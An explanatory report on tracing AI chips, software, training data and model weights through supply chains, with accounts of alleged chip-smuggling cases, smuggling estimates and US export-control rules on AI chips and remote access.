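# Tracing AI chips, software, data and model weights through the supply chain

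## What is traced, from chip design to retired model

Supply-chain traceability is the ability to establish, from records or tests, what an item is, where it came from, who has held it and where it is now. Certification schemes for sustainable commodities already depend on it because they check every company that handles a good between producer and buyer. In artificial intelligence, the items are the chips that do the computing, the programs and datasets that go into a model, and the model weights, which are the numbers learned in training and stored as files.

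Provenance means where an item came from and what went into it. Its chain of custody is the unbroken record of who held it and when. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new AI institutions, proposes using that record to hold the latest holder responsible if a chip goes missing. Location verification is any method of confirming where a chip is after its sale.

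### The life of an AI chip

An AI chip is a processor with thousands of cores that work in parallel on the matrix multiplications used to train and run a model. Engineers at a design company, most often NVIDIA, AMD or Broadcom, finish the chip's layout and send it to a factory (a "fab") as a GDSII file. From then on, both the designer and the fab hold the design.

Very few companies can do the next steps. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists TSMC of Taiwan as the maker of almost all advanced logic chips and ASML as the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory into one unit. However, China's own supply chain is starting to produce notable AI chips.

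A finished chip carries a serial number, and advanced AI chips also hold a unique cryptographic key, which can verify a chip's origin better than paper records can. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Erik Wood of the chipmaker Infineon describes a 2020 study of what location tracking would require if the company did final programming and testing in isolated secure rooms. Doing so would have turned a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one. Infineon instead writes a key into each chip at the factory, so customers can confirm its origin without seeing the paper trail.

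Server makers then fit the packaged chips into boards, servers and racks. Some sell under their own brand (Dell, Lenovo), and others build to order for another company's brand (Quanta, Foxconn). *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) calls this segment much harder to trace than the steps before it. A rack contains thousands of cheaper parts, and assembly takes place in Asia, in the United States and in countries close to the data centers, such as Mexico.

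A chip can reach its end user by several routes. Some customers buy from the chip designer, some from a server builder, and others through distributors and resellers, where chips become harder to trace. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) names only a few major distributors, chiefly TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. Distributors rarely deal with end customers and instead sell to resellers, which are smaller firms scattered around the world. One chip may pass through a server builder, a distributor and a reseller in turn. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, says in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* that each of these transactions is an opportunity for smuggling.

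Each handover produces documents: a purchase order, a commercial invoice, a bill of lading or air waybill for the journey, and a receiving report at the warehouse. An auditor could in principle use them to follow one chip through the supply chain. Avellar and Grunewald think following every chip is not feasible, because the chips pass through several jurisdictions and through foreign companies whose records American auditors cannot readily inspect. They propose checking random samples, and they warn that people can forge documents.

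Most chips end up with a data center operator. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have 65% of the world cloud-computing market, and they rent out AI computing by the hour. Carpinelli and colleagues observed in January 2026 that several AI labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, did not own large data centers and bought their computing from such companies. In these cases, one firm holds the chip and another uses it, and the two may be in different countries. Using chips over a network without taking delivery of them is called remote access, and even a perfect record of every chip's location would not show it.

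Chips leave service in small numbers from the start. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA processors at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where staff physically replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. The rest typically last only a few years, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary. The owner can then resell the chip or scrap it. Scrapping should also leave a record. Maarten Bron of the test-equipment company Keysight told Semiconductor Engineering that another device could in theory take on a decommissioned chip's identity if someone recovered the chip's secret identifiers.

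### The life of a model

Developers start building a model with other people's software. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) assembles a reference set of 48 open-source projects that AI developers are known to use in production. These projects depend directly on 4,664 packages, whose own dependencies bring the total to 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. Each line a developer chooses brings in nearly four more that the developer did not choose. The maintainers of each project hold the original code, and every developer holds copies.

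Training data has more varied origins. A company may use its own customer records, buy from a data broker, download a free collection, scrape websites or have another AI system generate examples. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a reference model for forensic investigators, lists the traces these routes leave: access logs on the seller's server, payments, and correspondence about the price. Any party to the deal may still hold the raw data. A dispersed crowd often does the labeling, so a third-party platform may also hold some of the evidence.

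The developer then trains the model on its own machines or on rented ones. If it rents them, the cloud company has a contract and usage logs. The training run produces the weight files, along with checkpoints (intermediate saves).

Training a model is harder to verify than building ordinary software. A programmer who compiles the same source code twice under controlled conditions gets exactly the same program, so a stranger can repeat the build and compare the results. But two training runs with the same procedure on the same machines give different weights, because tiny variations in scheduling and rounding compound over millions of steps. Nobody can check the developer's account by rerunning the training, so the record made at the time is, according to Cesarano and Monperrus, the only authoritative one.

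What happens to the weights next depends on the developer. Some keep them on their own servers and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish them, usually on Hugging Face, a hub that hosts more than two million models by the count in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026). Anyone who downloads a published model becomes a holder and can make new models from it:

- Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller dataset.
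- Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one.
- Merging averages the weights of several models.
- Quantization stores the weights at lower precision, to save memory.

Model lineage is the record of which earlier models a model derives from. A merged model has several parents, and a popular model may have thousands of descendants. Quantized copies often circulate under the parent's name even though they behave a little differently.

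To deploy a model, an operator adds prompts, filters and a user interface around the weights. The operator may be the developer, or a customer who uses the model remotely without holding the weights. Such a customer may not learn when the provider replaces the model. In one test of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, with no public changelog.

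Retirement has received the least attention. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's life into 32 stages, ending in decommissioning. Only two of the twelve earlier frameworks it compares extend that far. A provider retires a closed model by no longer serving it, but retiring a model whose weights have been published has very little effect, because people who downloaded the weights still have them.

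### Why files are harder to trace than objects

| Question | AI chip | Weight file |
|---|---|---|
| What is it? | A serial number, backed by a built-in key | A fingerprint of the file, good until somebody alters a byte |
| Where did it come from? | A handful of fabs and packaging plants | The developer's own training records |
| Who has held it? | One holder at a time, with invoices and shipping papers | Anyone who ever copied it, and each may hold it still |
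| Where is it now? | One place | Any number of places |

Someone who sells a chip no longer has it, but a file can be copied for almost nothing and the original holder still has it. An inspection can therefore prove less about weights than about chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors pick chips at random from a registry and ask the owners to send them in within 24 to 48 hours. An owner who cannot produce the chip would have to explain why. No such test exists for weights, because a company that produces the file on request shows only that it has one copy, and there may be others elsewhere.

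Chips are still hard to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that catalogs AI hardware, that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Using public sources, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to an owning company, but its catalog of data centers accounted for the location of only 15%. That search targeted large, visible sites, and a more thorough one would find more.

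Missing records can prevent people from tracing files even when they want to cooperate. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. Its report recommended that developers withdraw models trained on the collection where feasible, but nobody could list those models. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore consider a file traceable only if someone can list and verify all of its ancestors and descendants.

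### Hashes, signatures, attestation and bills of materials

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. The common SHA-256 method, for example, reduces a weight file of any size to 64 characters, and changing a single byte produces a completely different hash. Two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical. The hash does not show how the file was made.

A digital signature shows who vouched for a file and that nobody has altered it since. A developer signs a model's hash with a private key, and anyone who downloads the model can check the signature with the developer's public key. Signatures don't protect against an attacker who compromises the signer's own systems. Early in 2026, attackers got into the build pipeline of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models, and published a release that stole passwords and keys. The release had valid signatures because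 it came from the legitimate build system. Many models have no signature, which Batzolis and colleagues attribute to the lack of widely adopted standards.

Attestation is a device's cryptographically signed statement of its identity and the software it runs. In a GB200 system, for example, a private key that never leaves the device signs measurements of the device's state, and a chain of certificates links that key to NVIDIA. Ping-based location verification uses the same keys. It times a chip's signed reply to a trusted "landmark" server at a known place.

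A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. An entry for PyTorch, for example, might give its name, version number, supplier and hash. An AI bill of materials extends the list to models, training data and their origins. Both kinds describe one item at a time. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that no existing scheme links the lists to show how items descend from one another.

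### Reasons for tracing

Much of the interest in tracing chips comes from export controls, which forbid sending certain goods to certain places or people without a government license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs and enforces the American controls, which since 2022 have restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. BIS wants to know who will use the chips (the end user) and for what (the end use). Exporters find out through know-your-customer checks on who a buyer is, who owns it and what it will do with the goods. Diversion is moving chips to a place or user that the authorization does not allow.

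According to Avellar and Grunewald, NVIDIA or a server builder is not liable for what a reseller later does with the chips unless it knew of the plan. However, it must ask questions when it sees warning signs, and it may not deliberately avoid the answers. The reseller is liable wherever it is, but prosecuting a foreign reseller may require extradition. Enforcement requires serial numbers, custody papers and the chips' current locations. A chip registry would bring these together in a central list of identifiers, owners and declared locations. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require location verification for exported chips.

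Security requires a different set of records. In February 2024, researchers disclosed about a hundred models on Hugging Face that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them. A company needs component lists, exact versions and hashes, rather than shipping records, to check whether it is exposed to a threat like this.

In a product liability case, where an injured person sues over a defective product, the outcome would depend on which model, prompt and filter produced a given answer. Cesarano and Monperrus recommend tagging every answer with identifiers for all three, and report that no mainstream serving software does so. Copyright questions depend on what went into the training data and on what terms. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced licenses along about 232,000 chains from dataset to model to application and found that 62.3% had at least one link with an unknown license.

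Any international agreement on AI would need records of both chips and models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors locate chips once, either by declaration and visit or at the fab, and then monitor them. Countries that test each other's models would also have to confirm that the weights being tested are the ones in use. The narrow supply chain makes new chips easier to track. Chips already sold are harder to track when their owners are unknown, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are between hundreds of thousands and millions of these.

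Some of these purposes conflict. A developer that fully documents its training data helps its customers' security teams but may also give evidence to a copyright plaintiff. Cesarano and Monperrus list this legal risk, trade secrets, and license terms that forbid disclosure among the reasons companies keep model lineage opaque.

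## Court cases and trade records on diverted AI chips

Most of what outsiders know about AI chips reaching China illegally comes from cases where someone was caught or left records. Prosecutors have filed charges in the United States and Singapore, reporters have interviewed smugglers, and analysts have searched customs data and Chinese purchase notices. Very little of this evidence has been tested at trial, so it matters whether each claim rests on an allegation, a guilty plea or an analyst's inference.

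### The Super Micro indictment

The largest case so far is against three men connected with Super Micro, an American server builder. Prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed the indictment on March 19, 2026. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member who ran business development; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Federal agents arrested Liaw and Sun that day, while Chang remained a fugitive. All three are charged with conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States, and are presumed innocent. The account below is the prosecutors' and comes mainly from the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

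During 2024 and 2025, a company in Southeast Asia that prosecutors call Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers. Liaw and Chang allegedly directed the orders, working with brokers who had customers in China. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its site in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Neither the defendants nor Super Micro had a license to export the servers to China.

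The $2.5 billion is the value of everything Company-1 bought. The only figure prosecutors give for the part diverted to China is at least $510 million, for late April to mid-May 2025. They also allege that Company-1 could not store or use so many servers and that most went to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of total smuggling, therefore puts the diverted amount between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

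Company-1 ordered and received the servers, so the invoices and delivery papers could be accurate up to that point. The false record was the statement of who would use the servers. Super Micro's compliance staff put holds on shipments as the purchases grew, and they started audits, according to NonPro Archive's more detailed account of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases so that Company-1 would seem to have enough data-center space for the servers it was buying.

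The servers had allegedly left for China before Super Micro's auditors came to check on them in August 2025. Prosecutors say the defendants filled rented warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas to pass the audits. The defendants allegedly reused some of these replicas for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, after Sun and another broker put labels and serial-number stickers on them. Surveillance cameras filmed the two doing this. Avellar and Grunewald say that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. They advise inspectors to check the people showing them around against names submitted beforehand, test that the equipment runs, and look for tampering on the labels.

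Smugglers had reportedly used a similar method before. In testimony to a House committee in 2025, the policy analyst Gregory Allen cited a December 2024 report by the news site The Information that smugglers who had notice of an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other servers. The inspection that the Super Micro defendants allegedly tried to fool took place a year after that report. Serial number stickers can be attached to any server, but a replica without a working chip would fail a check that uses the cryptographic key inside the chip.

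The Justice Department did not say in its announcement what first drew investigators to Company-1. The case it described relies on the camera footage and on messages between the defendants, Company-1's executives and the brokers, none of which is ordinary export paperwork. Super Micro is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, said the men had deceived the company. Super Micro cut ties with them, and its independent directors opened an investigation.

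### Smaller prosecutions

In Florida, prosecutors allege that two men set up a fake real-estate company in Tampa to buy NVIDIA chips. Fortune (2026) reports that prosecutors told the court 400 A100 chips went to China through Thailand and Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two further attempts, one involving ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers and the other 50 newer H200 chips. The weak record in this case was the buyer's identity. Data-center processors are an odd purchase for a real-estate company, and a seller who compared the order with the buyer's line of business should have had questions. But Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of such comparisons as low.

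The case against a company called Hao Global has gone further and produced a plea deal. Based on that deal, Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100 chips as having reached China. The case is small compared with Super Micro's, but the evidence is much stronger because it comes from a plea rather than an untested charge.

Singapore arrested three people in early 2025 on suspicion of diverting AI servers worth $390 million, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Prosecutors charged them with fraud. A criminal case outside American export law can therefore center on where a supplier believed its servers were going.

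Press reports describe some cases that no court has examined. A broker who called himself William told The Information about a $120 million order of 2,400 H100s for a Chinese appliance maker. The order was large enough to require a visit from NVIDIA staff, but they came to check the installation.

### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

Megaspeed is a data-center company in Singapore and reportedly the largest importer of NVIDIA hardware in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg reported that between 2023 and November 2025 the company imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA processors, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. When NVIDIA cataloged the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 processors.

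That leaves 50,000 chips unaccounted for, though they are not necessarily in China. The import figure is a running total, while the inspection figure counts only chips at particular sites, so the gap would also include chips in storage, in transit or lawfully resold. An inventory kept by the owner could help establish where the chips are, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that general US recordkeeping rules do not require one, and BIS's export files add up past shipments without showing what is on site now. Epoch AI, which uses the Bloomberg figures, allows for anything from zero to 50,000 diverted chips.

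The US government began investigating Megaspeed before the press reports appeared. The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026), which carries an AFP report, gives a timeline based on a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments. Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 and asked NVIDIA for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. In June, NVIDIA put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list and federal agents inspected the company in person. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The departments confirmed this only in November 2026, after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had disclosed an extramarital affair, reportedly with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him. US officials suspect her of working with Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang denies giving her any confidential information.

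Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In a December 2025 statement quoted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), it said that inspections by BIS, a Malaysian ministry and NVIDIA had found no evidence of violations. In November 2026, NVIDIA still described the diversion claims as "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year." That month, Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, relayed a further Bloomberg finding that large imports had continued after NVIDIA said it had cut Megaspeed off. If that is right, NVIDIA's refusal to sell to Megaspeed did not stop it from getting NVIDIA chips.

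Jensen Huang denied in May 2025 that anyone was diverting NVIDIA's chips, and Tom's Hardware quoted the company's position as "there is no evidence of chip diversion." But Commerce asked for the Megaspeed records that same month, and prosecutors now say the $510 million of Super Micro servers were diverted in the weeks leading up to mid-May.

On December 3, 2026, three days after NVIDIA announced a tighter compliance program, CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgment of the smuggling. He also said that NVIDIA had learned at some point after 2024 that Megaspeed did not want NVIDIA to look into some of the chips at Megaspeed's data centers.

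In her opening statement, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of lying repeatedly to the public and to investors (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang's defense in his written testimony (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*) is that he believes Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them, and that he did not think Megaspeed was doing so. A seller's liability depends on what it knew, so Megaspeed's reluctance to show some of its chips matters as a possible warning sign.

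Huang's admission provides very little evidence about the scale of diversion. He told senators what he believed, but did not give a number of chips or list the routes. The Megaspeed investigation has not led to public charges.

### What trade and purchase records add

Researchers outside government can look for diverted chips in records that the smugglers' customers and the customs services create. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, a September study for the nonprofit research group C4ADS, combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data, and found three likely routes:

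- Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026.
- Traders sent 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.
- Companies with opaque ownership import chips in bulk. The example is Megaspeed, whose ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

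The university purchases show that a chip can be hard to spot even in a complete record. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that the chips are often part of large orders covering many products and vendors, where an American regulator would struggle to notice them. The evidence for the third route is the weakest of the three, because ownership ties are a reason to look more closely at Megaspeed's chips but don't show where the chips are.

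Together the first two routes total about $15 million, or 0.6% of what Company-1 allegedly spent at Super Micro. Kondi counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly and says the results almost certainly understate the true volume. Customs and tender records seem to catch buyers who are small, careless or unconcerned about being noticed. The last group may be large, because selling these chips is legal inside China and a Chinese buyer breaks no local law by naming them. Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, analyzed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and found many notices on official military channels that named restricted NVIDIA products. Such a notice proves that someone wanted the chip, but it takes a delivery record or the chip itself to prove that it arrived.

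Customs totals can reveal larger flows, though less precisely. The exports one country records to another should roughly match the imports the other records from it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI calls the $3.2 billion gap consistent with smuggling, but the gap does not prove it. Legitimate trade also produces gaps because customs services differ in how they value goods and assign their origin, and many servers contain no restricted chips. Investigators can use such a gap to decide which border to study, but not to identify individual shipments.

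### From detected cases to a total

Two research groups have tried to estimate total smuggling, including undetected shipments. In their CNAS paper, Grunewald and Fist gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. They repeatedly simulated two routes, one through shell companies that buy small lots from resellers and one through real cloud companies that buy large lots and send part of them on. They varied the inputs, many of which came from press reports. As a rough check, they found 132 offers of restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though they call these data patchy and probably unreliable. At their median, smuggled chips made up 10% of the training capacity China acquired that year, a total that also includes legal imports and Huawei's chips,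 some of which TSMC had made.

Epoch AI estimates how many chips were diverted to China in 2024 and 2025 using two methods. The first lists alleged cases on the export side, discounts them for errors and scales them up to account for undiscovered cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year. Averaging the two gives a median of 466,000 chips, with a 90% range from 211,000 to about 1.1 million. This is consistent with the figure of "over 450,000" chips that Tavenner cites. Epoch AI's headline figure of 660,000 describes the same chips in H100 equivalents, and is higher because a newer B200 counts as more than one H100. Both Epoch AI figures exclude chips outside China that Chinese companies use remotely.

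The two groups' estimates for 2024 are close (140,000 and 169,000), but they are not fully independent, which weakens the support each gives the other. Epoch AI used CNAS's figures for the number of Chinese sellers and their volumes, so the seller side of its model was bound to give a similar result.

The export side is easier to follow by hand. Epoch AI's list comes to about 157,000 chips. To get a total, multiply by the share of those chips that really reached China, then divide by the share of all diverted chips that has come to light:

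| Share of diverted chips detected | All 157,000 reached China | 80% of them did | All did except Megaspeed's 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,570,000 | 1,256,000 | 1,070,000 |
| 25% | 628,000 | 502,000 | 428,000 |
| 50% | 314,000 | 251,000 | 214,000 |
| 80% | 196,000 | 157,000 | 134,000 |

Assuming that 10% of diverted chips are detected, rather than 50%, multiplies the estimated total by five in every column. Excluding the Megaspeed allegation entirely lowers the total by about a third. The detection rate therefore affects the estimate more than the truth of any one case does, but it is also the number with the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and its plausible range is 10% to 80%.

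There are arguments for both ends of that range. Epoch AI expects detection to be better than for drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. Grunewald and Fist give reasons to expect worse detection. BIS had six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, and Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly limit its investigations inside China. Companies have little incentive to check more than the law requires, since only willful violations are crimes. Any public list will also omit some cases that investigators already know about. Epoch AI notes, for example, a long gap between the hold on shipments to Company-1 and the indictment.

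Two unproven cases also dominate the list. Super Micro accounts for about 80,000 of the chips and Megaspeed for 50,000, together more than four-fifths of the total. The Hao Global chips, backed by a plea deal, are about 1%. With so few large cases, the share of schemes detected can differ widely from the share of chips detected. Suppose there were ten schemes, one moving 80,000 chips and nine moving 5,000 each, and investigators found only the largest. They would have detected 10% of the schemes but 64% of the chips. Dividing the known chips by 10% would give an estimate of 800,000, when the true total was 125,000.

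Court cases are much better evidence of how records fail than of how often they fail. In the Super Micro and Florida cases, the alleged break in the record came after a front company had taken the order, and a false account of the buyer or end user concealed it. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many end-user statements, audits and inspections in the same years were honest, and prosecutors have no reason to count those.

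## Legal texts on tracking AI chips and access to them

When a seller accepts a false end-user statement, its legal position depends on what the rules required it to ask and record. The oldest American rules on this apply to any controlled export, including machine tools. The newest rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and covers customers who never take delivery of a chip.

### What every exporter must keep and ask

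BIS's Export Administration Regulations require the parties to a controlled export to keep their records of it for five years. The records include contracts, invoices, correspondence, notes and shipping papers, and BIS can demand to see them. The five years run from the export or from any later onward shipment or diversion the company knows of. A sale produces nearly all of these records anyway, and the general duty does not require buyers to count their chips afterwards.

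BIS's know-your-customer guidance covers the questions a seller should ask before a sale. It lists "red flags": a buyer who will not discuss the end use, a product that does not fit the buyer's business, an offer to pay cash for a very expensive item, a refusal of routine installation, and a freight company named as the final destination. In May 2025 BIS added red flags for AI chips, including a data center that cannot affirm that it has the power and cooling to run the servers. The false leases described in the Super Micro indictment would have served as an answer to this kind of question.

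Under the guidance, a seller may rely on what the buyer says without investigating further, unless it sees a red flag, in which case it has to ask about it. If the answers leave the seller concerned, it should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS in a license application. It may not protect itself by telling its sales staff to keep customers from mentioning the end use.

In these regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. Officials can infer that awareness when a company consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids them. A company that ships a restricted chip to China without a license faces civil penalties regardless of what it knew, but its knowledge matters when it lawfully ships the chip to a reseller in a third country who sends it on to China. Most of the alleged smuggling routes begin with a sale like that, so the seller's emails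 and compliance notes are as important as the shipping papers.

Since November 17, 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the regulations' list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) repeated in May that this applies even if the company's premises are in another country. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur could therefore hold a server unlawfully even if the server is at the address on the invoice.

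### Approved data centers

In October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the Data Center Validated End User authorization, a faster route for exports to data centers that BIS has examined in advance. Exporters can ship to an approved operator under one general authorization instead of getting a license for every order. In return, the operator must meet security standards, keep an inventory log of its controlled chips, report to BIS twice a year and allow on-site reviews by US officials.

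The company that houses the chips must keep the log, a running count that ordinary buyers do not have to keep. Most other export duties fall on the seller, who no longer has the chips. However, operators choose whether to apply. A company that planned to send its servers on to China would have little reason to invite the inspections, so the best records are likely to come from the operators that need the least monitoring.

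### Conditions for selling H200s to China

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed it would refuse any license to export advanced AI chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for NVIDIA's H200, AMD's MI325X and less powerful chips.

The limit uses total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Chips qualify if their TPP is below 21,000 and data moves between processor and memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second.

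The easier review applies only to exports from the United States. Shipments to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial, so a chip made in Taiwan has to pass through America first. The exporter must supply nine certifications. These are the ones that bear on tracing:

- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States tests every shipment there, though it may test a sample of each batch.
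- Exports of the product to China and Macau, measured in TPP, stay at or below half of what customers in the United States have received since the product's launch.
- The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons uses, and no barred party will get remote access to them.
- The company receiving the chips describes its know-your-customer procedures and its physical security.
- The exporter lists every intended remote user that is in China or seven other named places, or has its ultimate parent there.
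- If the recipient rents out computing power, it will not pass model weights trained on the chips to users the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.

The laboratory test is the strongest of these, because the examiner has no stake in the sale. It establishes what the chips are before they leave. After they arrive, nearly all the evidence is information that the exporter collects from the Chinese recipient and forwards. BIS commits to checking the certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate," but its investigators reportedly have little freedom to work inside China. The promise about model weights would be even harder to check, because weights are easy to copy. None of the nine certifications requires the exporter to confirm, a year later, where the chips are or who is using them.

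The January rule also treats Chinese companies differently depending on where the chips would go. An application to send H200s to a company in Shanghai gets a case-by-case review, but an application to send them to the same company's data center in Singapore faces a presumption of denial.

### The remote access rule

For years BIS held that renting out computing power was not an export. It said so in a January 2009 advisory opinion and again in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent time on the same chip in Malaysia without the data center breaking any export rule.

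The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of that gap. As an interim final rule, it took effect immediately, on November 19, but the public can comment until January 19, 2027. The rule uses the term "SI semiconductors" for the chips because an executive order has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. According to the agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

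The BIS rule controls hardware according to how its holder will use it, and does not redefine cloud computing as an export. A company needs a license to ship advanced chips abroad, or to transfer them within a foreign country, when it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data center that gives direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS will review applications case by case.

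"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in aggregate, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains. Dividing by the TPP of a single chip turns this into a number of chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H200s

That is about 95 servers with eight chips each. For NVIDIA's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, the threshold is 334 chips. Both thresholds are small for the industry. Even 758 chips is less than 1% of the processors that NVIDIA cataloged at Megaspeed's sites.

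The rule adds up the TPP of "linked data centers," which share work and data over a network as one system, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by spreading a customer over several of them. Suppose a Chinese company rents 500 H200s in Johor and 400 in Jakarta. Separately, the sites provide 7.9 million and 6.3 million TPP, and neither needs a license. If the sites are linked, the total is 14.2 million and the operator needs one.

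The exporter is responsible at the time of shipment, but responsibility can later pass to the data center's owner or operator through an existing BIS legal category, the "transfer (in-country)." This category includes a change in an item's end use or end user within one foreign country, so a transfer can occur even if the chip doesn't move. If a data center in Thailand that has served only Thai customers starts providing more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company, that change needs a license, even if the operator had no part in the original export. A data center that was already providing such access before publication has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions."

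US export rules normally don't cover products made abroad if American content makes up a small enough share of their value, but Morrison Foerster point out that this exception doesn't apply here. A covered chip is therefore still subject to the rules when it is inside a server built in Taiwan.

A separate part of the rule deals with physical diversion. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have an unacceptable risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. This changes what an investigator has to prove. Before November 19, a seller whose chips passed through Malaysia to China could argue about what it had known. Now a shipment to a non-American buyer in Malaysia needs a license whatever the seller believes, and a missing license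 is much easier to establish than a state of mind. (The same rule tightens the due diligence of chip foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs.)

### Why a chip's location does not settle compliance

Take 1,000 H200s at one site in Malaysia that BIS allowed the operator to import. Together they have a TPP of 15.8 million. Whether the remote access control requires a further license depends on who uses them and what for:

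| Use of the 1,000 chips | Does the control apply? |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian bank rents all of them | No |
| A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary rents all of them | Yes |
| The same subsidiary rents 500 of them | No, unless linked sites bring the total above 12 million TPP |
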